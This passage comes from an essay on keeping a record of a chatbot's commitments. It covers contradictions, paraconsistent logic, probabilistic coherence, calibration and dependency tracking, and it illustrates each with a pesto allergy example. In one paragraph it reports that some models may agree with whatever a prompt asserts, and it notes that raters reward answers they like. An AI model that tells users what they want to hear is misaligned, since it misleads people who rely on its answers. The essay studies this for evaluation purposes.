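GPT-5.2 had the best score, 0.62, which corresponds to x ≈ 0.20, meaning that about one in five of its proofs conflicts with its own judgments. The paper describes this as a nearly 40% chance, but the logarithm in the score magnifies small shares. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.27, the share is about 54%. Newer models may well do better, but even one proof in five is a lot for a test in which the model judges its own proofs.

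Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that these conflicts can be useful. A model that rejects its own bad step can correct it, whereas one that defends the step everywhere is consistent but wrong. Such a conflict shows a scorekeeper where to look for a mistake, and the scorekeeper can then use the solver to determine which of the two outputs was wrong.

### How far a commitment reaches

Closure is infinite because it contains every logical consequence of what Max has said, including ones that would take a thousand steps to derive and that no customer will ever think of. Arkoudas and Batzoglou hold that whoever asserts something becomes answerable for what others can infer from it. Someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France can't then deny that Paris is a city in France. That seems right for a single obvious step, but less obviously right for a consequence that nobody has found.

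Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the difficulty. Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. If the theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou assume, it also followed from them in 1990, and a mathematician who then accepted the axioms but denied the theorem held an incoherent position. Yet nobody could have held her to the theorem, because nobody could have shown her how to derive it from the axioms.

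Closure fails as an account of belief, since no one believes all the consequences of what they believe. It works better as an account of commitment, because people can be committed to things they have never considered. But others can hold a speaker to a consequence only if they can show that it follows. A remote consequence should therefore be treated as binding once somebody has derived it in steps small enough to check. The mathematician's position was incoherent all along, but the theorem goes on her record in 1995. She may then give up an axiom instead of accepting the theorem, as MacFarlane would allow.

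This makes the record depend on how thoroughly the scorekeeper has searched. Salla and colleagues gave their solver 30 seconds per question and counted a timeout as "unknown". A scorekeeper who allowed an hour might find contradictions that theirs missed. An evaluator who reports that a chatbot didn't contradict itself should therefore also report the time limit and the longest chain of inferences the software tried.

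Chaining inferences is riskier when the inferences have exceptions. For example, someone might infer that the jar follows the new recipe because it is from the new batch, and therefore that it contains no cashews. Each step is reasonable, but the factory might have filled the first new jars with leftover paste. Elenchus avoids this risk by never chaining inferences, so the expert has to accept the step from "new batch" to "no cashews" separately. That seems too strict for the chain from "contains cashews" to "contains nuts" to "unsafe for a guest with a nut allergy", which shouldn't need more questions. A scorekeeper could mark each inference as strict or as having exceptions, chain the strict ones freely, and ask again about the rest. How quickly confidence should fall along a chain is a question of probability rather than logic.

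### When the record already contains a contradiction

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose Max has said both that the pesto contains cashews and that it doesn't. The argument takes two steps:

1. The pesto contains cashews. (Max said so.)
2. Either the pesto contains cashews or the shop sells fireworks. (This follows from 1.)
3. The pesto doesn't contain cashews. (Max said so.)
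4. The shop sells fireworks. (This follows from 2 and 3.)

Logicians call this explosion. The same result follows directly from the definition of consequence, because no situation makes both of Max's claims true, and so none makes them both true while the shop sells no fireworks. A scorekeeper who applied closure to a contradictory record could attribute any claim to Max. This would be absurd, and it would make the record useless, because every chatbot that had contradicted itself once would have the same commitments.

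Burley's rules prevent this problem, and Salla and colleagues repair the record before a contradiction can spread. But an evaluator wants to keep the contradiction in the record and still work out what follows from the rest. One way is to draw consequences only from parts of the record that are satisfiable, using the solver's conflicting set to see which entries to keep apart. Max's claim that the recipe changed in March is unrelated to the contradiction about cashews, so its consequences still hold.

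The other way is to change the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every claim. In a scheme due to Nuel Belnap, a claim can be true, false, both or neither. If "the pesto contains cashews" is both and "the shop sells fireworks" is only false, then line 3 is true, and so is line 2, because its first half is true. But line 4 isn't true. The step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" fails because it works only if A and "not A" can't be true together.

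*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to a logic of this family. The software prompts the model to verify a claim and, separately, to refute it. A claim that the model both verifies and refutes is contradictory, and one it neither verifies nor refutes is undecided. In one example, the model neither verified nor refuted that America was discovered in 1492, since the answer depends on whose discovery counts.

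They tested this on 800 claims from two sets of factual questions, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 models, all now old. About 30% of the claims were classed as contradictory. Counting only claims with a definite verdict raised the average F1 score by about six points, but nearly half the claims had no such verdict. Model families differed widely, and in one breakdown by topic the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the claims, compared with about 20% for the Claude models. Given this gap, some of the contradictions may reflect a tendency to agree with whichever question was in the prompt.

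Using a logic that tolerates contradictions, Allen and colleagues started with 228 statements about the safety of medicines and derived 712 more. Of these, 92 were contradictory, including the conclusions that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. Under classical logic, any one of the 92 would have implied every possible statement about every drug. Here, each was marked as an error and the rest of the collection remained usable.

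Belnap's tolerant scheme, however, does not allow a kind of inference that people use constantly. For example, if the jar is from the old batch or the new one, and it isn't from the old one, then it is from the new one. A scorekeeper who abandoned this step everywhere would lose many consequences that Max should answer for. It makes more sense to keep classical logic for the satisfiable parts of the record and use a tolerant logic only when an inference relies on conflicting entries.

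### Whose assumptions decide

In the pasta conversation, a solver wouldn't find the contradiction between "This dish contains no nuts" and "This dish contains cashews" unless somebody added the premise that cashews are nuts. The case file in Salla and colleagues' experiment contained all such premises, but an ordinary chat has no case file, so whoever keeps the record has to supply them.

If a language model keeps the record, its assumptions come from training, and nobody has listed them. Elenchus limits the damage from false alarms, because the expert can contest them. But as Allen notes, a tension that the model misses leaves a gap that the expert doesn't know to ask about and the model can't report.

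False alarms are common too. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models 300 finished proofs to check, 53 of which contained an error. GPT-5.2 judged 84% of the 300 correctly, but approving every proof would have scored 82%. It rejected 12% of the sound proofs and correctly located the error in 64% of the faulty ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% overall and 88% on the faulty proofs, while DeepSeek-V3, an older model, wrongly reported an error in all 247 sound proofs. These were formal proofs, so checking them required no background knowledge. When an inference does depend on background knowledge, a model can make further mistakes.

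A scorekeeper needs to be chosen carefully when both it and the bearer are language models. *QED* (2026) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs that at first used the same model to write and to check, in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws, which the paper attributes to the checker and writer sharing habits of reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a similar weakness and addresses it by rewarding a model for assessing its own proofs accurately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, however, found that models do reject their own bad steps. The results may differ because their models saw each step alone, whereas the checkers read whole proofs, and a persuasive argument may lead a reader to accept a weak step. If so, a scorekeeper should judge inferences one at a time, without the surrounding text, and should preferably be a different model from the bearer.

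Using a different model changes whose assumptions the record depends on, but doesn't remove the dependence. An evaluator can make the assumptions visible by writing each one next to the entry that relies on it. The record would then state that Max's two answers are incompatible if cashews count as nuts. The allergist can accept that entry, and the botanist, who doesn't classify cashews as nuts, can see which assumption to reject and cross the entry out.

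The evaluator can often also get the assumption by asking the bearer. If Max says in the same chat that cashews are nuts, the premise is one of Max's own commitments, and the contradiction no longer depends on anyone else's view of whether cashews are nuts. The evaluator should word the question neutrally and preferably ask it before mentioning the contradiction, so that the answer isn't just a concession. The scorekeeper still needs some judgment, because Max could grant that cashews are nuts and that the dish contains cashews, yet deny that it contains nuts. To count that as a contradiction, the scorekeeper has to apply a rule of inference that Max's denial violates.

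## What evidence supports or undermines a claim

Anna can settle few of her questions by logic alone. When Max tells her that the green pesto contains no cashews and she asks how it knows, it replies that they aren't on the ingredient list. That is good evidence but not proof, because shops sometimes use old labels and factories sometimes fill the wrong jars. Most claims outside mathematics rest on evidence like this.

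For each such claim, a scorekeeper must determine what evidence would entitle Max to it, what evidence would require Max to withdraw it, and how much confidence the wording conveys. An up-to-date ingredient list would entitle Max to say that the pesto contains no cashews, and a laboratory test that found cashew protein would require Max to withdraw that claim. Even with the same ingredient list, Max would convey more confidence by saying "It contains no cashews" than by saying "It probably contains no cashews".

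### Support and defeat

What a piece of evidence supports depends on what else is on the record. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes an example from Brandom. "It's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but supports "it's unripe" if the berry is a blackberry. Similarly, a label printed in February is good evidence about the pesto if the recipe last changed in January, but poor evidence if the recipe changed in March.

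New evidence can defeat a claim in two ways. Epistemologists say that it rebuts the claim if it suggests that the claim is false, as the laboratory test does, and undercuts the claim if it only shows that the grounds for it are unreliable. News that the label is older than the recipe gives Anna no reason to think that the pesto contains cashews, but it means that Max can no longer rely on the label. Without other grounds, Max should say that it doesn't know. A scorekeeper who looks only for contradictions will miss undercutting evidence, because "the label is out of date" and "the pesto contains no cashews" can both be true.

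Muhammad tried this kind of challenge on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. When asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, Claude opposed a ban, partly because such companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged the conflict and granted that severe, widespread harm would make a ban more defensible, but it did not withdraw the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing a revision than at making one. However, this was a single exchange, and Claude's conditional answer may have been right, because a user's word about unnamed studies is weak evidence. A better test would supply a real study and check whether later answers still relied on the claim the study defeated.

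### How strong "probably" is

A scorekeeper who records a hedge has to decide how strong it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that gives models ten phrases with fixed ranges, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "likely" and 0.8 to 0.9 for "highly likely". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* instead takes its values from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. Fixed ranges make a test easier to score, but Anna has never seen them, so in an ordinary chat the human averages are a better guide to what Max has told her. Readers interpret the same phrase differently, so the record should contain a range.

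The content of a claim may bias the program that records it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models interpret the same expression as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. A scorekeeping program that already treats the pesto as free of cashews could therefore read Max's "probably" as too high a probability. The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking the program what "probably" means without telling it what the claim is about.

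### The rules for numbers

Once claims have numbers, the rules of probability do the work that satisfiability did for flat assertions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten such rules, including these:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent
- P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B
- P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

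Suppose Max gives a probability of 0.7 that the pesto contains cashews and, in answer to another question, 0.4 that it doesn't. These add up to 1.1, which is a fault because bets at those probabilities can guarantee a loss. If each probability is the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 when the claim is true, someone who accepts Max's prices will pay 70p for one ticket and 40p for the other. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend £1.10, receive £1 and lose 10p either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is immune to Dutch books if and only if a single probability distribution fits them all. Such probabilities are called coherent, and Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that no further test of the same answers can then show them to be incoherent.

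The size of the loss depends on the unit. Here the loss is 0.1 for each pair of one-pound tickets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) divides the loss by the total staked on both tickets, which would give 0.05 for the same pair. Each number would also have to move by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.35, to make the pair coherent.

The test applies whether or not Max bets or believes anything. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. The numbers 0.7 and 0.4 are a problem for Anna because her estimate of the danger depends on which way she asked.

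### A hundred claims at 99%

Suppose Max makes a claim about each of 100 products, and each claim has a probability of 0.99. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If 0.95 is enough for entitlement, Max is entitled to each claim but not to their conjunction, and there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. Philosophers discuss a similar case, the preface paradox, in which an author stands by every sentence of a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes.

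Without independence, the rules allow the joint probability to be anything from 0 to 0.99. If all of Max's answers come from one database, they may well be right or wrong together, and the joint probability could be close to 0.99.

This limits what a solver can show about entitlement. If Max asserts all 100 claims flatly, their conjunction follows, so Max is committed to it without being entitled to it. If Max then adds that at least one of the claims is false, a solver will report a contradiction. If the claims are graded instead, the whole set is coherent, and the added claim has a probability of 0.63. A scorekeeper should treat the admission as a comment on how reliable the list is, and shouldn't remove any particular claim because of it.

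Uncertainty also accumulates along a chain of inferences. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on a classical result that a conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties if every step is valid. If Max starts from a claim with a probability of 0.98 and takes five valid steps, each using one new premise at 0.98, the uncertainty can reach 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, so the premises guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 0.88. Steps that have exceptions lower it further. If Max states the conclusion at 0.97, the scorekeeper should ask for grounds beyond the chain.

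### Testing models for sure losses

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day, asking each question in a separate session. Software then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the parts add up to 0.7833.

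Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less. Every model had a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

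Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B up to about ten times less coherent. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had an effect. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. As with contradictions, the choice of bearer therefore matters, because the same weights would look coherent in a record of that one conversation but not in a record of separate sessions.

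Making answers coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models forecast better, so they built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies that would guarantee a loss if it bet on them. It became more consistent on the rules it had been adjusted for, but not on others, and its forecasts didn't improve.

A low rate of violations can also be misleading. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used two-step questions, such as asking for the mayor of the town where a company has its factory. A model should be at least as confident in its answer when it is told the town as when it has to work out the town itself. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, a Qwen reasoning model broke this rule on 31% of questions. When they asked the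 model to state its confidence, the rate fell to 4.9%, but mainly because the model nearly always claimed to be almost certain. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer passes this test, but is inconsistent when asked about two answers that can't both be right.

### Reading confidence from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, which they revised in November 2025, propose a way to obtain a degree of confidence without asking the model for one. They call it a credence, the standard term for how strongly someone believes something on a scale from 0 to 1. The method uses the question "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". This total is as(p), and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. The credence is then

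cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent leaves out replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss allergies. Suppose we ask whether the pesto contains cashews, and the model gives a probability of 0.56 to assent, 0.24 to dissent and 0.20 to everything else. Its credence is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7. If we ask whether the pesto is free of cashews, the totals might be 0.32 for assent and 0.48 for dissent, which gives 0.4. The formula doesn't require the two credences to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, because they regard coherence as a standard that credences can fail to meet and don't want to build it into the definition.

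The method also leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that it does", because counting a model's hedges as part of its credence would prejudge whether the two match. It measures only the belief that a model's answers reveal, so it would fail for a model that could lie.

A commitment record contains only what the software printed, so a credence of 0.7 doesn't belong in it. An evaluator can still use the number to find unhedged answers that might easily have been the opposite.

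Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a model ought to be coherent depends on its training. A toaster isn't irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, and they think the same is generally true of a model trained only to predict text. The standard for that model's internal states is how well they predict, and the text it learns from is full of contradictions. Further training for truthfulness gives those states a new standard, truth. Because truths never contradict each other, the norms of coherence then apply to the model.

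The philosopher James Joyce's argument for coherent degrees of confidence uses the Brier score, taken here as the sum of squared errors, so a lower score is more accurate. Suppose the credences are 0.7 that a jar of pesto contains cashews and 0.4 that it doesn't, which is incoherent because they add up to more than 1. They score 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 if the pesto contains cashews and 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 if it doesn't. The coherent credences 0.65 and 0.35 score 0.245 and 0.845, so they are more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every case.

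It is uncertain whether training makes a model aim at truth. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they also reward answers they like. But an evaluator can require coherence without settling what a model's internal states aim at. A railway timetable has no aims, but it is faulty if it lists a train as arriving before it leaves, because passengers can't plan a journey with it. Anna needs coherent answers for the same reason.

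Hofweber and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to norms for updating on new evidence, because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. This uncertainty is less of a problem for a commitment record. If Anna uploads a photograph of the label, the evidence is in the conversation, and a scorekeeper can check whether Max's next answer reflects it.

### Calibration

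A speaker is well calibrated if the claims they make at each level of confidence turn out to be true that often, so that 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess somebody's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34%, but they were right just under 10% of the time. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports much larger gaps on a difficult test, where models that got only 16% to 29% of the answers right overstated their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points.

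Good calibration doesn't make a particular answer informative. If Max is right about 97% of the shop's products and says "97%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help Anna tell a safe answer from a dangerous one. Matta and colleagues make this point and add that calibration depends on the set of questions. For example, Max could be well calibrated on questions about the whole shop but badly overconfident on questions about nuts.

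A speaker can be calibrated and still be incoherent every time. Suppose half of all jars contain cashews (an example adapted from Kato (2026), *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*). Asked whether a jar contains cashews, Max says 100% or 0% and is always right. Asked whether the jar is free of them, Max always says 50%, and half the time it is. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but for any one jar they add up to either 150% or 50%. Kato found a similar case in the documentation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities. The documentation called the model calibrated, and an earlier version of the documentation also showed an example where the probabilities for a question and its negation added up to 119%.

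These two claims can both be true, but calibrated answers must be coherent on average. Kato uses this to detect miscalibration without knowing any of the right answers. If a model's probabilities for claims and their negations add up to 1.1 on average, its probabilities for the claims, the negations, or both must be miscalibrated. Using a more general version of this method, Kato found miscalibration in all seven confirmatory tests, which covered four models. Passing such a test would prove little, because a model can be coherent and wrong about everything.

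### Confidence and readiness to answer

A model's stated confidence may track something other than the chance that its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they gave their ratings.

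Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers it gave from answers it withheld. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model gave an answer than whether the answer was right, by 0.16 on average. Confidence calculated from the answers' token probabilities showed no such gap.

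Part of this is what we would expect if a model withholds an answer whenever its estimate of being right is low, because that estimate will then predict the choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore took four models that don't write out their reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the choice (median score 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Google's Gemma 4, internal activity just after the answer predicted the later choice with a score of 0.94 and correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran also derived a direction specific to stated confidence from that activity. Shifting the model's internal state along this direction just before it made the choice changed how often it withheld its answer.

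This evidence is weaker for reasoning models, whose token probabilities at the final answer are a poor measure of their uncertainty. In four of the seven available comparisons, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the token probabilities did. Kumaran also stresses that stated confidence carries some information about the truth. But giving an answer to a user is close to undertaking a commitment, so "I'm 90% sure" may indicate how ready Max is to make a claim more than whether Max is entitled to it. Saying "I'm 90% sure" isn't an adequate reply if Anna asks for grounds.

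### Answers that survive a change of context

An evaluator can check whether a model's answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, instead of asking the model for a confidence rating. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) introduce a measure of this in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, which they call cross-contextual consistency. They put a neutral sentence before a question, such as a remark that artists can release EPs at any stage of their careers before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers.

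Averaged over 16 models, the score separated right from wrong answers better than the alternatives did (AUROC again, where 0.5 is guessing):

| Task | Stated confidence | Agreement among repeated answers | Consistency across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Long factual answers | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Short factual questions | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
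| Common-sense questions | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| School statistics | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement over stated confidence comes from asking the model more than once. The added sentences help a little more. On school statistics, none of the methods is much better than guessing.

Dragonevskiy gives one reason why a model's answers change with the context. Suppose half the writers in the training text say that a brand of pesto contains cashews, half say that it doesn't, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim that the pesto contains cashews a higher probability when a question is written in the first group's style. That is correct as a prediction of text, but the question's style is no evidence about what the pesto contains. A larger model trained in the same way on the same text would still do this, because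 this kind of training never compares the answers across styles.

A stable answer can still be false. Wu and colleagues found questions on which models tended to repeat a wrong answer whatever the context, and a model that had learned an outdated recipe would also keep repeating it. Stability supports a claim only if someone has checked how often stable answers to that kind of question are right. Even then, news that the recipe had changed would undercut that support.

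### What a stated 90% is about

Suppose Max says "90%" when Anna asks whether the pesto is free of cashews. This could be a claim about the world, about Max or about Max's past answers, and different evidence would count against each:

| What "90%" could mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The available evidence makes it 90% likely that the pesto contains no cashews | A flaw in that evidence, or evidence that Max left out |
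| Max's own degree of confidence is 0.9 | Token probabilities or behaviour that point to a different degree |
| Nine in ten of the answers Max gives at 90% are right | A count of how many were right |

Sometimes the wording shows which one applies. "There's a 90% chance" is about the pesto, and "I'm right about nine times in ten" is about past answers. "I'm 90% sure" is harder to classify. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between having a credence of 99% in a claim and believing that its chance is 99%, and they suggest splitting "I am quite sure that p" into p and a comment on the speaker's own state. But Anna asked about the pesto and doesn't need a report on Max's internal state. A scorekeeper should therefore record "90%" as a graded claim about the world unless the user has asked about the model itself.

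Max's past answers are then part of the grounds for its claim. If only 75% of the allergen answers it gave with 90% confidence were right, Max isn't entitled to say 90% about the pesto on its own authority, even if the number exactly matches its internal state. It could still be entitled to the claim by citing better evidence, such as a recent test of that batch.

If the jar turns out to contain cashews, Max must withdraw the claim, but this doesn't show that 90% was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Only a larger sample can show that. If Max gives 100 independent answers at 90%, about ten should be false. If 25 are false, that is five standard deviations more than expected, and the scorekeeper should stop giving Max's "90%" a star on questions of that kind.

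## Keeping the record through a long conversation

When Max withdraws a claim, the scorekeeper may have to review other entries too. Max may have given that claim as a reason for other claims, and Anna may have planned a dinner around them. Unless the record shows which claims were given as reasons for which, nobody will remember fifty messages later which answers depended on the withdrawn one.

### How each move changes the record

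Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built debating software on rules that Henry Prakken published in 2006. People and language models use it to argue about British politics. A language model labels each sentence as one of six moves, and the software then updates the speaker's record:

| Move | Example | Effect on the speaker's record |
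|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The pesto contains no cashews." | Adds the claim, unless the record already covers it |
| Why | "Why do you think so?" | None |
| Since | "Because the supplier changed the recipe." | Adds the reason, unless the record already covers it |
| Question | "Does it contain almonds?" | None |
| Concede | "You're right, the label is old." | Adds the other speaker's claim |
| Retract | "I take back what I said about the recipe." | Removes the claim |

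The debate ends when a speaker concedes the other side's opening claim or retracts their own.

Asking "why" commits nobody to anything, but the other speaker still has to give a reason. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) describe an earlier system with a "question store", a list of the premises that the players still have to prove. A scorekeeper could keep a similar list of the challenges that Max never answered.

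Before the software adds a claim, a language model judges whether the speaker's record already covers it, so that "no cashews" and "free of cashews" don't count as two commitments. Robinson and colleagues describe this as checking whether the record entails the claim, but their prompt tells the model to check whether the claim is "already in or semantically similar to" the record. A claim can be similar to the record without being entailed by it. If Max has claimed that the pesto contains no cashews and then claims that it contains no nuts, the sentences are similar, but the second also rules out every other nut. A model that judged them similar would leave the second claim off the record, which would then not show that Max had ruled out walnuts.

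Software that discards entailed claims would lose information even if its test for entailment were perfect. Suppose Max first claims that the pesto contains no nuts and later, after reading a laboratory report, that it contains no cashews. The software discards the second claim because the first entails it. If Max then finds almonds on the label and retracts the first claim, the record no longer contains the second, although Max asserted it separately and on better grounds. It would be safer to keep both entries and record that the first implies the second.

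The software also doesn't record which reason supports which claim. Using "since" adds the reason to the same flat list as everything else. If Max offers a reason before any challenge, the software labels it as a claim. Retracting a reason therefore removes that reason but leaves the conclusion on the record, with no sign that it has lost a reason.

### Recording what a claim rests on

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds these links. Its system keeps a dependency map with four parts: a model of which situations each speaker finds plausible, a network of claims and objections with a label for each claim's standing, a list of each speaker's commitments, and a record of which other claims each claim rests on. A language model translates each message into one or more of eight operations, and ordinary software carries them out.

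| Operation | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The label lists no cashews." | Adds an active claim that rests on no other |
| Hypothesize | "So the pesto should be free of them." | Adds an active claim and lists its supports |
| Support | "The supplier told us the same." | Adds a support to an existing claim |
| Undermine | "That label is from February." | Adds an objection and changes an active claim to weakened |
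| Revise | "I was wrong about the recipe." | Labels the claim abandoned |
| Expand awareness | "There may be two recipes on sale." | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered |
| Resolve | "Then we agree that it has no cashews." | Labels the claim resolved |
| Question | "Why do the labels differ?" | Adds an open question |

Active and resolved claims are in good standing, and weakened and abandoned ones aren't. The speakers can resolve a claim only if it is in good standing and the map contains no objection to it. Unlike Robinson and colleagues' software, the map keeps withdrawn claims and only changes their labels, so an evaluator can still see what Max used to maintain.

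To check a claim, the software starts at its entry, follows the links to everything it rests on, then to whatever those claims rest on, and so on. If Dep\*(a) stands for claim a together with everything the software reaches in this way, and S for all the claims in good standing, then

a is grounded if and only if Dep\*(a) ⊆ S

The software stops as soon as it finds a claim outside S. The check doesn't use a language model, and its running time grows at most linearly with the size of the map.

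A claim can be grounded even if Max has no right to make it. An observation rests on no other claim, so it passes the check automatically. If Max invents a label and nobody objects, every claim that rests on it is grounded too. As with Brandom's default entitlement, somebody still has to look at the jar to find out whether the label is real.

He and colleagues define several of their operations by what each speaker knows and believes. "Undermine", for instance, makes situations where the claim is true less plausible to the speakers. But the check uses only the links and the labels, so an evaluator who wanted to know only what a retraction affects could delete the model of the speakers' beliefs and get the same answer.

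### What falls when a claim is withdrawn

To see how the map handles a retraction, take four claims from Anna's chat, and assume that cashews are the only thing her guest has to avoid:

| Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. The supplier removed cashews from the recipe in March | Nothing else |
| 2. The pesto contains no cashews | Claim 1 |
| 3. Anna's guest can eat the pesto | Claim 2 |
| 4. The pesto comes in small jars | Nothing else |

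Max then learns that the supplier only announced the change, and withdraws claim 1. The software finds everything affected by following the links backwards:

- X₀ contains every claim that lists claim 1 as a support, which is claim 2.
- X₁ adds every claim that lists a member of X₀ as a support, so it contains claims 2 and 3.
- X₂ adds nothing new, so the search ends.

Claims 2 and 3 have lost their support, and claim 4 is unaffected. A search that stopped after one step would have missed claim 3, the one that could harm Anna's guest.

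The search correctly reports the affected claims without changing their labels. Max asserted claims 2 and 3 itself and hasn't taken them back, so it is still committed to them. It has lost the grounds it gave for them, but no one has shown that they are false. The scorekeeper should remove the stars from both claims and ask Max whether it still maintains them.

Suppose we add claim 5, that a laboratory found no cashew protein in the pesto, as a second, independent support for claim 2. In He and colleagues' map, the operation "support" puts claim 5 on the same list as claim 1, and the check requires both to stand. The extra evidence therefore makes claim 2 easier to lose, because it now fails if either claim is withdrawn. When Max withdraws claim 1, claim 2 fails even though the laboratory result is untouched.

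To avoid this, the record has to store the two supports as separate sets:

Supports(2) = { {1}, {5} }

A claim then stands if nobody has withdrawn or undermined it and every member of at least one of its sets stands. Withdrawing claim 1 breaks the first set but not the second, so claims 2 and 3 both keep their support. If the laboratory tested only the new batch, its result would support claim 2 only together with a sixth claim, that Anna's jar is from that batch. The record for claim 2 would then be { {1}, {5, 6} }. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system, which He and colleagues cite as a forerunner, kept separate justifications for each claim.

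Separate sets of supports require a different search. The software should start with claims that need no support, then keep adding claims that have a complete set until no more qualify. Otherwise two claims that rest only on each other could both remain standing, as they can under He and colleagues' check. Someone also has to judge whether two supports are independent. If the laboratory had only copied the supplier's announcement, claim 5 would rest on claim 1 and fall with it, but the software could detect this only if the record included that link.

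### How well the map works

He and colleagues compared their system with one that retrieves relevant passages from the conversation, whether or not later statements have replaced them. Five language models answered questions using each system:

| Test | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|
| Changing facts, answer needs one fact | 0.46–0.95 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Changing facts, answer needs several | 0.04–0.13 | 0.64–0.74 |
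| Open conversation, relevant statement later revised | 0.202 | 0.249 |
| Open conversation, no relevant statement revised | 0.353 | 0.347 |

The first two rows give the range of accuracy across the five models, and the last two give average scores from a language model judge.

In the test of changing facts, the system reads up to 18,332 numbered facts and then answers questions about the current values. Later facts replace 35% to 40% of the total. Hand-written templates identify facts about the same thing, and the system treats the one with the higher number as current. Most of the improvement on single facts comes from discarding old ones. When GPT-4o-mini used ordinary retrieval but only from current facts, it scored 0.98 on single facts and 0.23 on questions that needed several. With the full system, it scored 0.97 and 0.72. The full system did better on the harder questions because it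 links one fact to the next, such as a person to a sport and the sport to a country. These links don't connect reasons to conclusions, so we can learn little about retraction from these results.

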